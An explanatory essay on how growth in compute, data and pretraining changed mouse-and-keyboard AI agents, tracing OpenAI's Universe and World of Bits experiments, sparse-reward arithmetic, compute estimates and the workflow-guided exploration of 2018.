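# How much the growth of compute and data since 2017 has mattered for AI agents that use a mouse and keyboard

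## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A computer-use agent is a program that works through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. OpenAI first tried to train such agents in 2016 and 2017, mostly by trial and error. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) described agents that learned a range of web tasks this way, but the agents performed far below human level even on small web forms.

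The tasks of 2026 are much longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on real desktops, takes an agent more than 250 steps per task on average, while the original OSWorld took fewer than 30. People need a median of about 1.6 hours for each of its 108 workflows. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 72.6% on the part of the benchmark that runs without internet access, at roughly 40 minutes per task. This is a partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a stricter measure, the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and even the best models score low on this measure. OpenAI has since released a newer model with better computer use, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Agents in 2026 still leave many long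 jobs unfinished, but nobody would have given such jobs to the agents of 2017.

Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's recent agents, credits their progress to an increase in scale, which Chu guessed was "like 100,000x" in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the first attempt at such agents, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the attempt came far too early because the language model had to come first.

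These two explanations overlap, since training a language model itself uses a great deal of compute and data. They imply different answers to whether the 2017 method would have worked if OpenAI had run it, unchanged, with 100,000 times the compute. If it would have, the early agents lacked only scale. Otherwise, they needed something that scaling up the same method would not have supplied.

### One flight booking

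Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest one-way flight from Oslo to Rome on 14 March, using a web page with two text boxes, a calendar and a search button. The page is the agent's environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be a screenshot, the page's DOM (Document Object Model, the browser's structured list of the elements on a page, with their text and positions), or both. It then takes an action, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing text or scrolling.

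The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed. Here it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. An untrained policy clicks more or less anywhere on the page, while a good one puts nearly all the probability on clicking the "From" box, then on typing "Oslo". *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, represents the policy as π(aₜ | Hₜ), the probability of action a at step t given the history H of everything observed and done so far. The history matters because a single screenshot of fares doesn't show, for example, whether the agent has already checked the other airline.

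An episode is one attempt at the booking from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of observations and actions in that episode. A demonstration is a trajectory that software recorded from the screen and mouse while a person made the booking.

The reward is a number that measures how well the agent's attempt went. In the usual setup described by Hu and colleagues, the agent receives 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise, over trajectories of 50 to 200 steps. Such a reward is sparse when almost all attempts receive the same number. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of flight booking, where a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions. An agent that fills in both cities correctly but picks the wrong date gets the same 0 as an agent that only clicks on the page margin.

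### How the policy learns

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method. It shows the network each observation from the demonstrations and adjusts the weights so that the action the person took becomes more probable. It uses no reward, and the agent does not need to interact with the page during training.

The weakness shows up when the agent runs on its own. If the cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it averages 0.2 mistakes over 20 steps and two over 200. But a mistake can bring up a page that no demonstrator ever visited, such as an error message. The policy has nothing to copy there, so it may keep making mistakes on every remaining step. This is why Hu and colleagues give two rates. The expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task, but in the worst case the total cost grows with the square of the length, so a task ten times longer can have a hundred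 times the total cost.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns from its own attempts at a task. Most current agents use some form of policy gradient, which works roughly as follows. If the agent makes ten attempts at the booking and one succeeds, the average reward is 0.1, so the successful attempt scored 0.9 above average and each failure 0.1 below. Training then adjusts the weights to make every action in the successful attempt more probable, in proportion to that 0.9, and every action in the failures slightly less probable.

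This method is crude, because if the successful attempt included a pointless click on an advertisement, that click becomes more probable too. The error averages out only over many attempts, as pointless clicks also appear in failures. Working out which steps deserved the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. If all ten attempts fail, every attempt is exactly average, so the method doesn't change the weights.

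RL's advantage is that it trains the agent to achieve the desired result, such as a correct booking, whereas behavioural cloning trains it to imitate a person. With RL, the agent can find a shorter sequence of actions than any demonstrator used, and it can practise recovering from its own errors.

Both methods can start from a network with random weights. In pretraining, the network trains on a large general body of text, images or video before any work on the task. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a large part of the internet. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy distinguishes two results of this training. The network picks up a great deal of knowledge, and it also develops general-purpose machinery for spotting and continuing patterns. The knowledge alone helps the flight booker a lot, because a network that has trained on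 millions of travel pages doesn't need trial and error to connect "Depart" with a date or "FCO" with Rome.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on chosen examples. When the examples are demonstrations of computer use, it is behavioural cloning with the same arithmetic but a much better starting point.

A typical modern agent goes through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then RL. According to Hu and colleagues, most of the leading agents are pretrained models that take in both text and images, and their developers treat the model itself as the policy and train it with a policy gradient. The order of the stages matters. Chu told Sequoia Capital that a model has to be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL starts, which is consistent with the case of the ten failed attempts. The 2017 agents were trained with behavioural cloning and RL, but they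 were not built on a language model.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the arithmetic that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Developers often don't publish the figure, but outsiders can estimate it. The rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* is:

training compute ≈ operations per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

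A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so the last two terms together give the number of examples the network has processed, including repeats.

The 3 is there because training takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. After each forward pass, training works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. Each layer needs two calculations, one for its own weights and one for the signal it passes to the layer below, and each takes about as much computation as that layer's forward pass.

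A forward pass takes about two operations per connection in the network, because each connection multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a sum. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has nearly the same number of connections as parameters (the adjustable weights), so the rule simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

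Epoch AI applies the rule to the original transformer of 2017. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. Multiplying these three numbers together, and then by three, gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Because the rule is a product, increases in network size and data multiply, so a network a thousand times larger that trains on a hundred times as many examples uses 100,000 times the compute.

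For older networks that take in screenshots, a compute estimate has to count connections instead of weights. A convolutional layer, the standard design for images in the 2010s, slides each small filter across the whole picture, so each weight is used in thousands of multiplications per pass. One of Epoch AI's examples mistakenly uses the size of the image in place of the size of the filter. For a 400-by-400 image with five channels, and sixteen 5-by-5 filters that move two pixels at a time, it gives about 10¹² FLOP. The correct figure is 1.6 × 10⁸, about 6,400 times smaller. The same error in an estimate for a 2017 agent would make 100,000-fold growth look like sixteen-fold growth.

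RL requires compute that the rule leaves out. Pretraining text already exists, but an RL agent has to produce its own trajectories, and each action in them requires another forward pass.

When the size of the network or the data is secret, training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they reached, typically 30–50% in large training runs. For closed models, even those inputs can be guesses. Epoch AI labels its weakest estimates "speculative", meaning the 90% interval runs from about 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate, and its GPT-4 estimate is one of these. That uncertainty in the modern figure alone means a multiplier of 100,000 could be anything from about 3,000 to 3 million.

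### Four things called scale

Chu's single multiplier covered both compute and training data, in both pretraining and RL. One number is not enough to explain why the first agents failed, because at least four quantities grew and they have different units.

| Quantity | Usual unit | For the flight booker |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | FLOP | General training on text and images, before any booking |
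| RL compute | FLOP | Producing its own attempts and learning from them |
| Human demonstrations | Trajectories, or hours of recording | People booking flights while software records them |
| Practice in environments | Episodes, and the number of distinct tasks | Attempts made, and the variety of booking sites |

More RL compute doesn't always mean more practice. Ten thousand attempts by a large network use far more FLOP than ten thousand by a small one, so a thousandfold rise in RL compute may come entirely from using a bigger network. Practice is also limited by delays that faster chips don't remove, such as the time a booking site takes to load. Hu and colleagues count this waiting among the main bottlenecks in training these agents.

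The quantities are not in a fixed proportion to one another, either. In the same Sequoia Capital interview, Isa Fulford, who also worked on OpenAI's agent, called the data for RL "minuscule" compared with the data for pretraining. A sum over all the compute would then mostly measure pretraining, and could hide whether RL had changed much.

### What would count as evidence

Comparing the agents of 2017 with those of 2026 shows that something worked but can't show what, because all four quantities changed over those years, as did the network designs, the RL algorithms and the tests.

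A controlled comparison changes one quantity and holds the rest fixed. If researchers train the same network on the same booking pages with a thousand demonstrations and then with a hundred thousand, any difference in success is due to the number of demonstrations. They could also run the same RL for the same number of episodes, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. Real experiments seldom change only one quantity. A pretrained network is usually also larger, and an agent that receives the DOM has an easier job than one that has to find the search button among raw pixels, so comparing two systems that observe different things is a poor test of any other difference between them.

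Even clean experiments may not separate the contribution of each quantity, because the effect of one can depend on another. Another million episodes of practice will do very little for a policy that never completes a booking, but will greatly improve one that completes one in ten. If pretraining raises the agent's success rate from zero to one in ten, practice will hardly matter in an experiment without pretraining and will matter enormously in an experiment that adds it after pretraining. Both results would be correct, so the most informative experiments add the same quantity at more than one starting point.

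## OpenAI's Universe and World of Bits, 2016–2017

OpenAI's first computer-use agents grew out of Universe, a platform it released on 5 December 2016 to turn ordinary software into training environments. World of Bits, which Karpathy worked on, was the part of Universe that dealt with web pages. Casey Chu said that the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, was codenamed "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*.

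### How Universe worked

Universe ran each program inside a Docker container, a sealed package that holds everything the program needs, and connected the agent to it through VNC, a standard system for controlling a computer remotely. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse events. Turning a program into an RL environment normally requires some access to its internals, so that the training software can pause it, read its state and feed it actions. Universe didn't need this access, so in principle any existing program could become an environment. bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform* (2016) singled this out as the difference from earlier attempts.

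The first release of Universe had more than 1,000 environments, including Atari games, Flash games and small browser tasks such as tic-tac-toe. But according to OpenAI's documentation, only a few hundred supplied a reward. In the others, an agent could press keys and watch the screen, but reinforcement learning had no signal to learn from. The environments with rewards also clicked through the start menus automatically so that training could begin at the interesting part of the game. This saved time but removed the part of a game most like ordinary computer use.

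The actions were so basic that pressing a key and releasing it were separate events. If an agent pressed the up arrow and never released it, the browser treated the key as held down for the rest of the episode, whatever other keys the agent pressed. Unless the designers simplify the actions first, an untrained network has to learn to release keys, which people do without thinking.

### What OpenAI hoped for

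OpenAI wanted one agent that could learn many tasks and apply what it had learned to new ones, an ability called transfer learning. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, expected Universe's main product to be general-purpose algorithms that would also be useful in robotics and language processing, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). The intended practical uses were filling out online forms, answering e-mails and updating spreadsheets. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said success would mean having a collection of tasks so varied that an agent could do well across them only by learning something general.

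OpenAI was betting on the variety of environments. On launch day, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Import AI* that the strategic contest in AI was moving from fixed datasets to environments and computation (Clark, 2016). Large public datasets had sped up other parts of AI, and Universe was supposed to do the same for RL. The plan was for agents to gain general knowledge by practicing on many different programs, without pretraining on text.

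Emma Brunskill, an RL specialist then at Carnegie Mellon University, liked the platform but told MIT Technology Review that she doubted it would lead to general AI. She worried that learning by trial and error involves many errors, which are harmless in a game but unacceptable in a setting such as a classroom. The same problem arises on the live web, where an agent that clicks at random might eventually make an unintended purchase.

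### Why OpenAI dropped Universe

Universe lasted about 16 months. In April 2018 OpenAI replaced it with Gym Retro, a collection of classic console games, and marked the old code as deprecated. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Retro Contest* (2018), that it could not "get good results" with Universe because the environments ran asynchronously, could run only in real time, and often relied on unreliable detection of the game's state from the screen.

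In most RL environments, the game advances one step when the agent acts and then pauses until the next action. Programs in Universe ran asynchronously, so they kept going while the agent chose its next action, and OpenAI warned in its documentation that a successful agent could not take "thinking breaks". The default rate was 60 frames per second, or 16.7 milliseconds per frame. If the connection and the agent's calculation together take 100 milliseconds, the action arrives six frames late, and a racing car may have left the road by then.

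The delay also makes learning harder. Universe sent the picture through VNC and the reward through a separate channel, so the two could arrive out of step. An agent that crashed might receive the penalty with a picture from before or after the crash, and training would then attribute the penalty to the wrong action.

Universe environments ran only in real time, which limited how much an agent could practice. A fast computer can run a simple simulated game many times faster than a person plays it, but a Universe environment produced one hour of experience per hour on any hardware. Getting more experience per hour required running many containers at once, and the interface allowed one agent to control several. But each container ran a whole program, often with a full web browser, so a thousandfold increase in practice required roughly a thousand times as many running programs.

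The last complaint follows from the decision not to access the program's internals. Without that access, software has to read a game's score off the screen, and any misreading gives the agent a false reward. An RL algorithm treats a false reward like a real one, so it reinforces whatever the agent happened to be doing.

These faults affect whether the 2017 method would have worked with 100,000 times the compute. At least in the fast games, much of that compute could not have gone into a bigger network, because the game keeps running while the network chooses each action and a bigger network takes longer to choose. Someone would have had to rebuild the environments first.

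### Whether better environments would have been enough

The people involved have since given explanations beyond engineering. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its RL research, called Universe a correct idea that came perhaps a decade too early, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of his remarks. In that account, the system was unwieldy and models trained on many environments together did not generalise. Karpathy told Patel that an agent that presses keys and clicks around in the hope of a reward gets one too rarely to learn, however much compute it uses.

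Gym Retro offers a partial test because it removed the faults OpenAI had complained about. It runs the game in step with the agent and reads the score from the console's memory. OpenAI used it for a transfer learning contest in which algorithms could train on existing levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and then had 1 million timesteps, about 18 hours of play, on each new level. People got two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each new level, but they scored far higher than any algorithm OpenAI tried.

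One of those algorithms was PPO, a policy-gradient method that Schulman had invented. Training PPO on the old levels first nearly doubled its score on the new ones and put it ahead of all the alternatives, including a crude program that tried random button sequences and replayed those that scored well. So experience transferred between levels of similar games, and the policy's starting point made a large difference.

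This is good evidence that Universe's engineering was only part of the problem. Even with reliable environments and 18 times as long on each new level, RL agents were still much worse than people at the skill Universe was meant to teach. But this doesn't show how agents would have done on web pages, because a platform game requires quick reactions and almost no reading, while a booking form requires reading and can be filled in slowly. The evidence for web pages has to come from World of Bits.

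### The three task sets of World of Bits

Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with the realism of the web, but RL needs a clear reward and an environment that behaves the same way every time, and real websites provide neither. They therefore built three sets of tasks that balance realism and control in different ways.

MiniWoB consists of 100 synthetic web pages, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the size of an Atari screen. The top 50 pixels show an instruction, and the 160-pixel square below contains the task, such as clicking a button, moving a slider or picking a date. The instruction and layout change between episodes, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one position. Because the researchers wrote the pages, each page can check the result and issue the reward directly, without the screen-reading that made other Universe environments unreliable. The reward runs from −1 for failure to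 1 for success, and slower successes earn less.

FormWoB uses real flight-booking sites, including United's. The agent gets a query with the details of a trip and has to fill in the site's search form. When the form is submitted, the browser sends the site a request that lists each field with its value, such as the departure city or the date. This makes scoring easy, since software can compare these values with the ones in the query. The reward therefore depends on the submitted values and not on how the agent filled in the form.

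QAWoB is the most open-ended set. Crowdworkers, people hired online for small jobs, wrote questions that people could answer using a particular website, then demonstrated how to find the answers with a keyboard and mouse. The worker's answer is the fixed standard for rewarding the agent. This made it easier to collect a wide range of tasks, because nobody had to program a separate check for each question.

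For the two sets built on real sites, training on the live web would have caused problems. Fares change by the hour, companies redesign their pages, and thousands of practice episodes would put a load on other people's servers. Shi and colleagues therefore recorded the traffic between browser and website while people did the tasks. During training, the software answered the agent's requests from this recording, so the agent seemed to be on the live site but never reached it, and an episode would run the same way a year later.

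The copy was only an approximation, because a recording contains only the responses to what people did, and a half-trained agent does many things no person would. If it opens a help page that none of the demonstrators visited, the recording has no page to return. This is less of a problem for form-filling than for browsing, because the software can score the submitted request without the airline's reply. Still, an agent that trains on recordings gets little practice recovering from unusual mistakes.

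### What the agent observed and did

The policy was a small convolutional network that took in an image of the page and chose a cursor position and a mouse action to perform there. On MiniWoB, Shi and colleagues placed the possible cursor positions 8 pixels apart, which gives a 20 by 20 grid on the 160-pixel square. At each position the agent could move the mouse, drag or click, so it had 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 possible mouse actions at every step.

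The grid simplified the task considerably, because the agent chose among only 400 points in a square of 25,600 pixels. The same spacing on a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, a modest size even in 2017, would give 12,288 points, about 31 times as many. A random click on a real desktop is correspondingly less likely to hit anything useful.

Shi and colleagues gave the agent three other kinds of help:

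- They banned some key combinations. A browser has many shortcuts that can wreck an episode; Ctrl+W, for instance, closes the current tab.
- The agent did not have to spell. Where a query had separate slots for the details, such as the departure city, it could choose an action that typed out the whole content of a slot. Entering "Oslo" then takes one choice among a few slots, whereas there are about 457,000 ways to type four letters.
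- The software compared the words of the query with the text on the page and passed the matches to the network. If the query mentioned a departure date and the page had a field labelled "Departure date", the network received a signal that the two belonged together.

The last two matter most for the comparison with later agents because they stand in for reading and writing, which a language model would provide. Word matching is a poor substitute. It connects "departure" with "departure", but not "leaving on" with "Depart" or "Rome" with "FCO", links that pretraining would have supplied.

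The 2017 agent received text from the page as well as pixels, and it chose from a much-reduced set of actions. This made its tasks easier than the ones a person faces, so its failures cannot be explained by a lack of any assistance.

### Training

The first stage was behavioural cloning. For MiniWoB, the researchers used about 17 hours of human demonstrations, roughly ten minutes for each of the 100 tasks. They split the recordings into 12 steps per second because dragging and hovering depend on how the mouse moves between clicks. This produced about 720,000 pairs, each containing an observation and the person's action.

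This number makes the dataset look larger than it was. Frames a twelfth of a second apart are nearly identical, and in most of them the person is only moving the mouse. Someone who clicks once every two seconds produces 23 frames without a click for each frame with one. If an episode takes five seconds, ten minutes per task gives the network about 120 examples from which to learn what the task is. That is plenty for a page with one big button, but very little for a form with several fields and instructions that change every time.

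RL then continued from the cloned policy, running 12 environments in parallel for up to 1 million steps. At 12 steps per second, a million steps is about 23 hours of practice in a single browser, which a person could match in a working week. The training used very little compute by the standards of 2026.

### Results

Shi and colleagues reported the agent's success rate as a percentage of the human success rate. If people complete a task 90% of the time and the agent completes it 45% of the time, the agent scores 50%.

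| Agent or task | Success relative to people |
|---|---|
| MiniWoB, random actions | 20.8% |
| MiniWoB, after behavioural cloning | 24.8% |
| MiniWoB, after RL | 34.8% |
| MiniWoB tasks that need mouse and keyboard | 7.8% |
| MiniWoB compound tasks | 4.3% |
| United flight form, training queries | 20–30% |
| United flight form, test queries | 16% |

The surprisingly high score for random actions follows from the design of the pages. On a page whose only button is 40 pixels wide and 40 high, the button covers 25 of the 400 grid points. A third of the actions are clicks, so one random action in 48 presses it. A random agent takes 120 actions in ten seconds, which gives it a 92% chance of success. If pressing a second button of the same size ends the episode in failure, the chance is still about 50%. A few dozen such pages are enough to raise the average over 100 tasks to a fifth of the human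 level, even if random actions never succeed on the rest.

The 34.8% after training is therefore less impressive than it looks. Random actions scored 79.2 percentage points below people. Cloning closed 4 points of that gap and RL another 10, so training closed about 18% of it in total.

Cloning probably did so little because the network had not learned what to do even on ordinary pages, since ten minutes of examples per task were too few for a network that started with no knowledge of buttons, words or dates. The usual objection to cloning, that small mistakes accumulate over long tasks, can't be the whole explanation, because most MiniWoB tasks take only a few actions. RL gained more, and the easy pages probably helped, because a weak policy that already succeeds fairly often by luck gives RL successes to reinforce.

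The two lowest MiniWoB scores support the same conclusion. They were on tasks that need both mouse and keyboard, such as clicking a text box and then entering a particular word, and on compound tasks, which string several such operations together. These are the tasks most like real work on a computer. The agent could almost never succeed at them by luck, because it had to get every part right. It also had the most to learn on these tasks and the fewest successes to learn from.

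On the United form, the agent scored low even with help with typing and word matching. Its score dropped from training queries to test queries, which shows a failure to generalise, because the site was the same and only the details of the trip were new. The training score is more informative than the drop, because the agent could have done very well on those queries just by memorising them. It reached 20–30% of human level on trips it had practised, so it had trouble learning the task itself.

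This result could have come from too small a network, too few demonstrations, too little practice, or too little prior knowledge. Shi and colleagues did not train the same network on a hundred times as many demonstrations, or start from a pretrained one, so their experiments can't separate these causes. The experiments do rule out Universe's real-time design as the main cause, because a web form waits for the next click, and an action that arrives 100 milliseconds late usually does no harm.

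World of Bits called the results of standard supervised learning and RL adequate, but said that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", as quoted by The Decoder, and invited further advances in modelling. Karpathy was much harsher eight years later, telling Patel that "we shouldn't have been working on that". He had chosen the project because he doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and wanted an agent that, more like an accountant, does knowledge work in the real digital world.

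In the paper, RL started from a policy trained on human demonstrations, so his description of an agent that stumbles about and mashes keys does not quite fit. But that policy was only 4 points better than random actions, which makes the description close enough for the harder tasks.

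## Why random clicking earns almost no reward, and the workarounds of 2018–2019

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that the failure came from sparse rewards and the network's lack of "power of representation", meaning useful internal descriptions of words, buttons and pages. Current agents get these descriptions from a language model.

If sparse reward was the only problem with the 2017 method, researchers could have fixed the method by making success more frequent. But they would also have had to change the network if it couldn't connect an instruction with a page. Researchers tried both approaches in 2018 and 2019, mostly on MiniWoB pages.

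### How fast the odds shrink

The World of Bits agent chose among 1,200 mouse actions at every step. A 16-by-16-pixel button covers four positions on the agent's grid, and only a click presses it, so four of the 1,200 actions work. A policy that picks actions at random presses the button once in 300 tries on average. If a task needs three such presses in a row, the policy succeeds about once in 27 million tries (300 × 300 × 300).

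At 12 actions per second, 27 million tries of three actions take 78 days in one browser, which OpenAI could have shortened to a few days by running a few dozen browsers. A sequence of five actions would take about 32,000 years in one browser. If OpenAI had used Chu's whole 100,000-fold multiplier for more attempts by the same blind policy, the agent could have managed tasks about two actions longer (log 100,000 / log 300).

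A better policy benefits far more from the same increase. A policy that is right half the time at each step completes a 16-step task about once in 65,000 tries.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Tries per success, 3 steps | Tries per success, 16 steps | Steps added by 100,000 times as many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 27 million | 4 × 10³⁹ | 2 |
| 50% | 8 | 65,536 | 17 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 5.4 | 109 |
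| 99% | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1,146 |

Whether 100,000 times the compute would have been enough therefore depends on how OpenAI used it. More attempts help very little when the policy clicks at random, but making each step more accurate helps enormously, because the improvement applies again at every step.

### Relaxing the assumptions

This calculation assumes that the agent gets no partial credit, learns nothing along the way, and must complete the only correct sequence without a mistake. Some of these assumptions are too strict for real pages.

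Many mistakes do no harm. A click on blank space changes nothing, so the agent can click again. In a ten-second episode with 120 random actions, the agent has about a 1 in 130 chance of pressing three buttons in the right order, allowing for harmless misses in between.

A single harmful button can undo much of this. Suppose the page also has a submit button of the same size that ends the episode. Each click that does anything is as likely to end the episode as to be right, so the agent completes three steps at most one time in eight, however long it has. With nine harmful buttons, it completes them at most one time in a thousand. The odds depend on the ratio of right actions to harmful ones, which tends to fall as pages gain links and menus.

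Forms often accept their fields in any order. With three fields there are six correct sequences, which cuts the number of tries from 27 million to 4.5 million. With seven there are 5,040, which helps only about as much as making the task a step and a half shorter.

Partial credit makes the biggest difference. If the page rewards each correct press immediately, and one success is enough to learn a step, the agent needs about 300 tries per press. Three presses then take about 900 tries and 16 take about 4,800, because the tries for each press add up instead of multiplying.

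Training doesn't help until the agent first succeeds. It then makes the actions that led to the success more likely, so the next success comes sooner. The 27 million is therefore an estimate of the wait for the first reward, and the rest of training could be quick.

Liu and colleagues rebuilt Alaska Airlines' mobile flight search, which has more than 200 page elements and takes at least 11 actions in a typical episode. The agent could earn partial credit for correct fields, but only after filling in all the required ones. They estimated a random agent's chance of earning any reward at less than 10⁻²⁰. At a billion attempts per second, the first reward would take more than 3,000 years on average.

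### Why identical failures teach nothing

The agent doesn't improve during that wait, for the same reason that ten failed bookings leave the weights unchanged. GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in training language models, compares each attempt's reward with the average over a group of K attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

An agent with success rate p fails every attempt in a group of K with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. *I-SDPO* (2026) reports that 18.5% of groups of 16 fail completely at a success rate of 10%, but only 0.33% do at 30%. At one success in 27 million tries, only about one group of 16 in 1.7 million contains a success.

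Subtracting the average isn't what causes the problem. Written as a sum over every possible trajectory τ, a policy gradient adjusts the weights in the direction

Σ R(τ) ∇π(τ)

where R(τ) is the trajectory's reward, π(τ) is its probability under the current policy, and ∇π(τ) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. If every trajectory earns the same reward c, the sum equals c × ∇Σπ(τ). The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so no change in the weights can alter their sum, and the result is zero. It makes no difference whether c is 0, −1 or 100.

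The gradient also fades when rewards are merely almost identical. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that its size is at most

6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the model's output, γ measures how sensitive the network is to its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. For the three-press task, σ is about 1/5,200, which makes the last factor 1/300. This is only a ceiling, and the actual gradient can be much smaller.

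These statements are about the exact gradient, which an agent would get from infinitely many attempts. More attempts give a more precise estimate of the gradient but don't make it bigger. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives an extreme example, a long chain of H steps with a reward only at the far end. If the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time at every step, the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), even though the policy is far from the best one.

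The same work shows that although the chain is hard for policy gradients, other algorithms solve it in a number of attempts that grows only as a power of its length. These algorithms keep track of which states the agent has visited and send it towards unfamiliar ones. So the 2017 agents were limited by their method, and it was possible to learn the task by trial and error. But the algorithms are only guaranteed to work this well on problems small enough for them to keep a table of every state, and a page with a few text boxes has far too many states for that.

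Razin and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate and more random choices of output didn't solve the problem, while a little supervised fine-tuning before RL worked well. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. These models were already pretrained and needed only a small adjustment, whereas the World of Bits agent started from random weights and improved little from 17 hours of demonstrations.

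Pretraining hasn't eliminated the problem. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined 16,882 steps of a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems, with eight attempts per group, and found that in 59% of the steps every attempt in the group earned the same reward, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that such groups were also common when training agents to use phone screens, and tended to become more common as training went on. In some of these groups every attempt succeeds, so identical rewards don't always mean the model is failing. The mathematics run could also still learn from its remaining steps, whereas a policy that clicks at random on a long form learns from almost none.

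### How many bits a reward carries

Karpathy described RL to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields only a single number. *bits per sample*, an essay on Patel's website, works out how narrow the straw is. If an agent succeeds with probability p, then learning whether it passed or failed gives it at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the result is a coin toss. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.011 bits, because the agent was almost certain to fail and finding out that it failed is hardly news. For the three-press task it is about a millionth of a bit.

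A demonstration carries much more information. If the agent had probability p of finding the right answer itself, seeing that answer gives it −log₂ p bits, so less likely answers give more. One demonstration of the three presses gives 24.7 bits, as much as about 25 million blind attempts. Text is also rich in information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the maximum at 16 bits per token early in pretraining, falling to a few bits once the model predicts text well.

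The essay adds that the unproductive stretch is longer than a plot of H(p) suggests. It assumes, by analogy with pretraining, that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. An agent that starts with a success rate of one in 27 million needs more than seven such improvements, and the reward is informative only near the end of the last one.

But the number of bits in the reward can't fully explain how fast a model learns, since RL on language models often produces large gains within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests that some bits are more useful than others. A reward concerns only success at the task, while most of the information in a page of text has little to do with any particular task. A few bits of reward are enough when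 the model is already close to a good policy, but an agent that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the reward, including what a button is.

According to the essay, extra parameters don't help much when the reward supplies so little information for a network to learn from. It bases this on the general record of RL from scratch and reports no experiment on web pages. If that is right, OpenAI would also have gained little by putting the 100,000-fold increase in compute into a bigger network, at least with the same training method.

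### Workflows that narrow the search

Liu and colleagues kept the demonstrations but no longer trained the network to copy them. They used each demonstration to work out what kind of action belongs at each step, and let the agent explore only among actions of that kind. For forwarding an email, the workflow might be to click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, and click "Send". The workflow doesn't specify which email or which address.

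The software builds these workflows automatically by listing every description that fits each action in a demonstration, using a small language the researchers wrote. A click on Bob's email could be described as a click on any element of that type, or on any element near the text "Bob". The first description is too loose and the second too tied to that one demonstration, so a simple workflow policy learns by RL which descriptions tend to lead to rewards. It then picks at random among the actions that fit the chosen description.

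Limiting each step to the elements that fit a workflow makes random exploration more likely to succeed. On a page with 50 elements, four random choices in a row are all right once in 6.25 million tries on average. If the workflow leaves three candidates at each step, they are all right once in 81 tries.

The workflow policy can't do the tasks reliably because it ignores what is on the page when it picks a description. On an email task, it succeeded only 3% of the time, but a second, neural policy learned from those successes and reached 99%. The neural policy never trained on the demonstrations themselves, so it couldn't overfit to them.

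For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same network by cloning followed by RL. The cloned agents tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because that click appeared in every demonstration while the clicks before it varied. Some got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. On 11 harder tasks, most from the new MiniWoB++ set, workflows beat cloning by an average of 42 percentage points.

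The claimed 100-fold gain in sample efficiency comes from a test on several of the hardest tasks, where workflows with 10 demonstrations beat cloning with 1,000. The figure refers only to the number of demonstrations, not to compute or practice episodes. The number of demonstrations is one of the quantities people call scale, and increasing it from 10 to 1,000 helped less than making better use of the original 10.

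On the Alaska form, the agent earned an average reward of 0.97 from a single demonstration, while the World of Bits agent earned 0.57 from about 80. This comparison is much less controlled, because Liu and colleagues' network worked directly with the DOM and the older one mainly used pixels. Switching networks alone had already improved results on most MiniWoB tasks.

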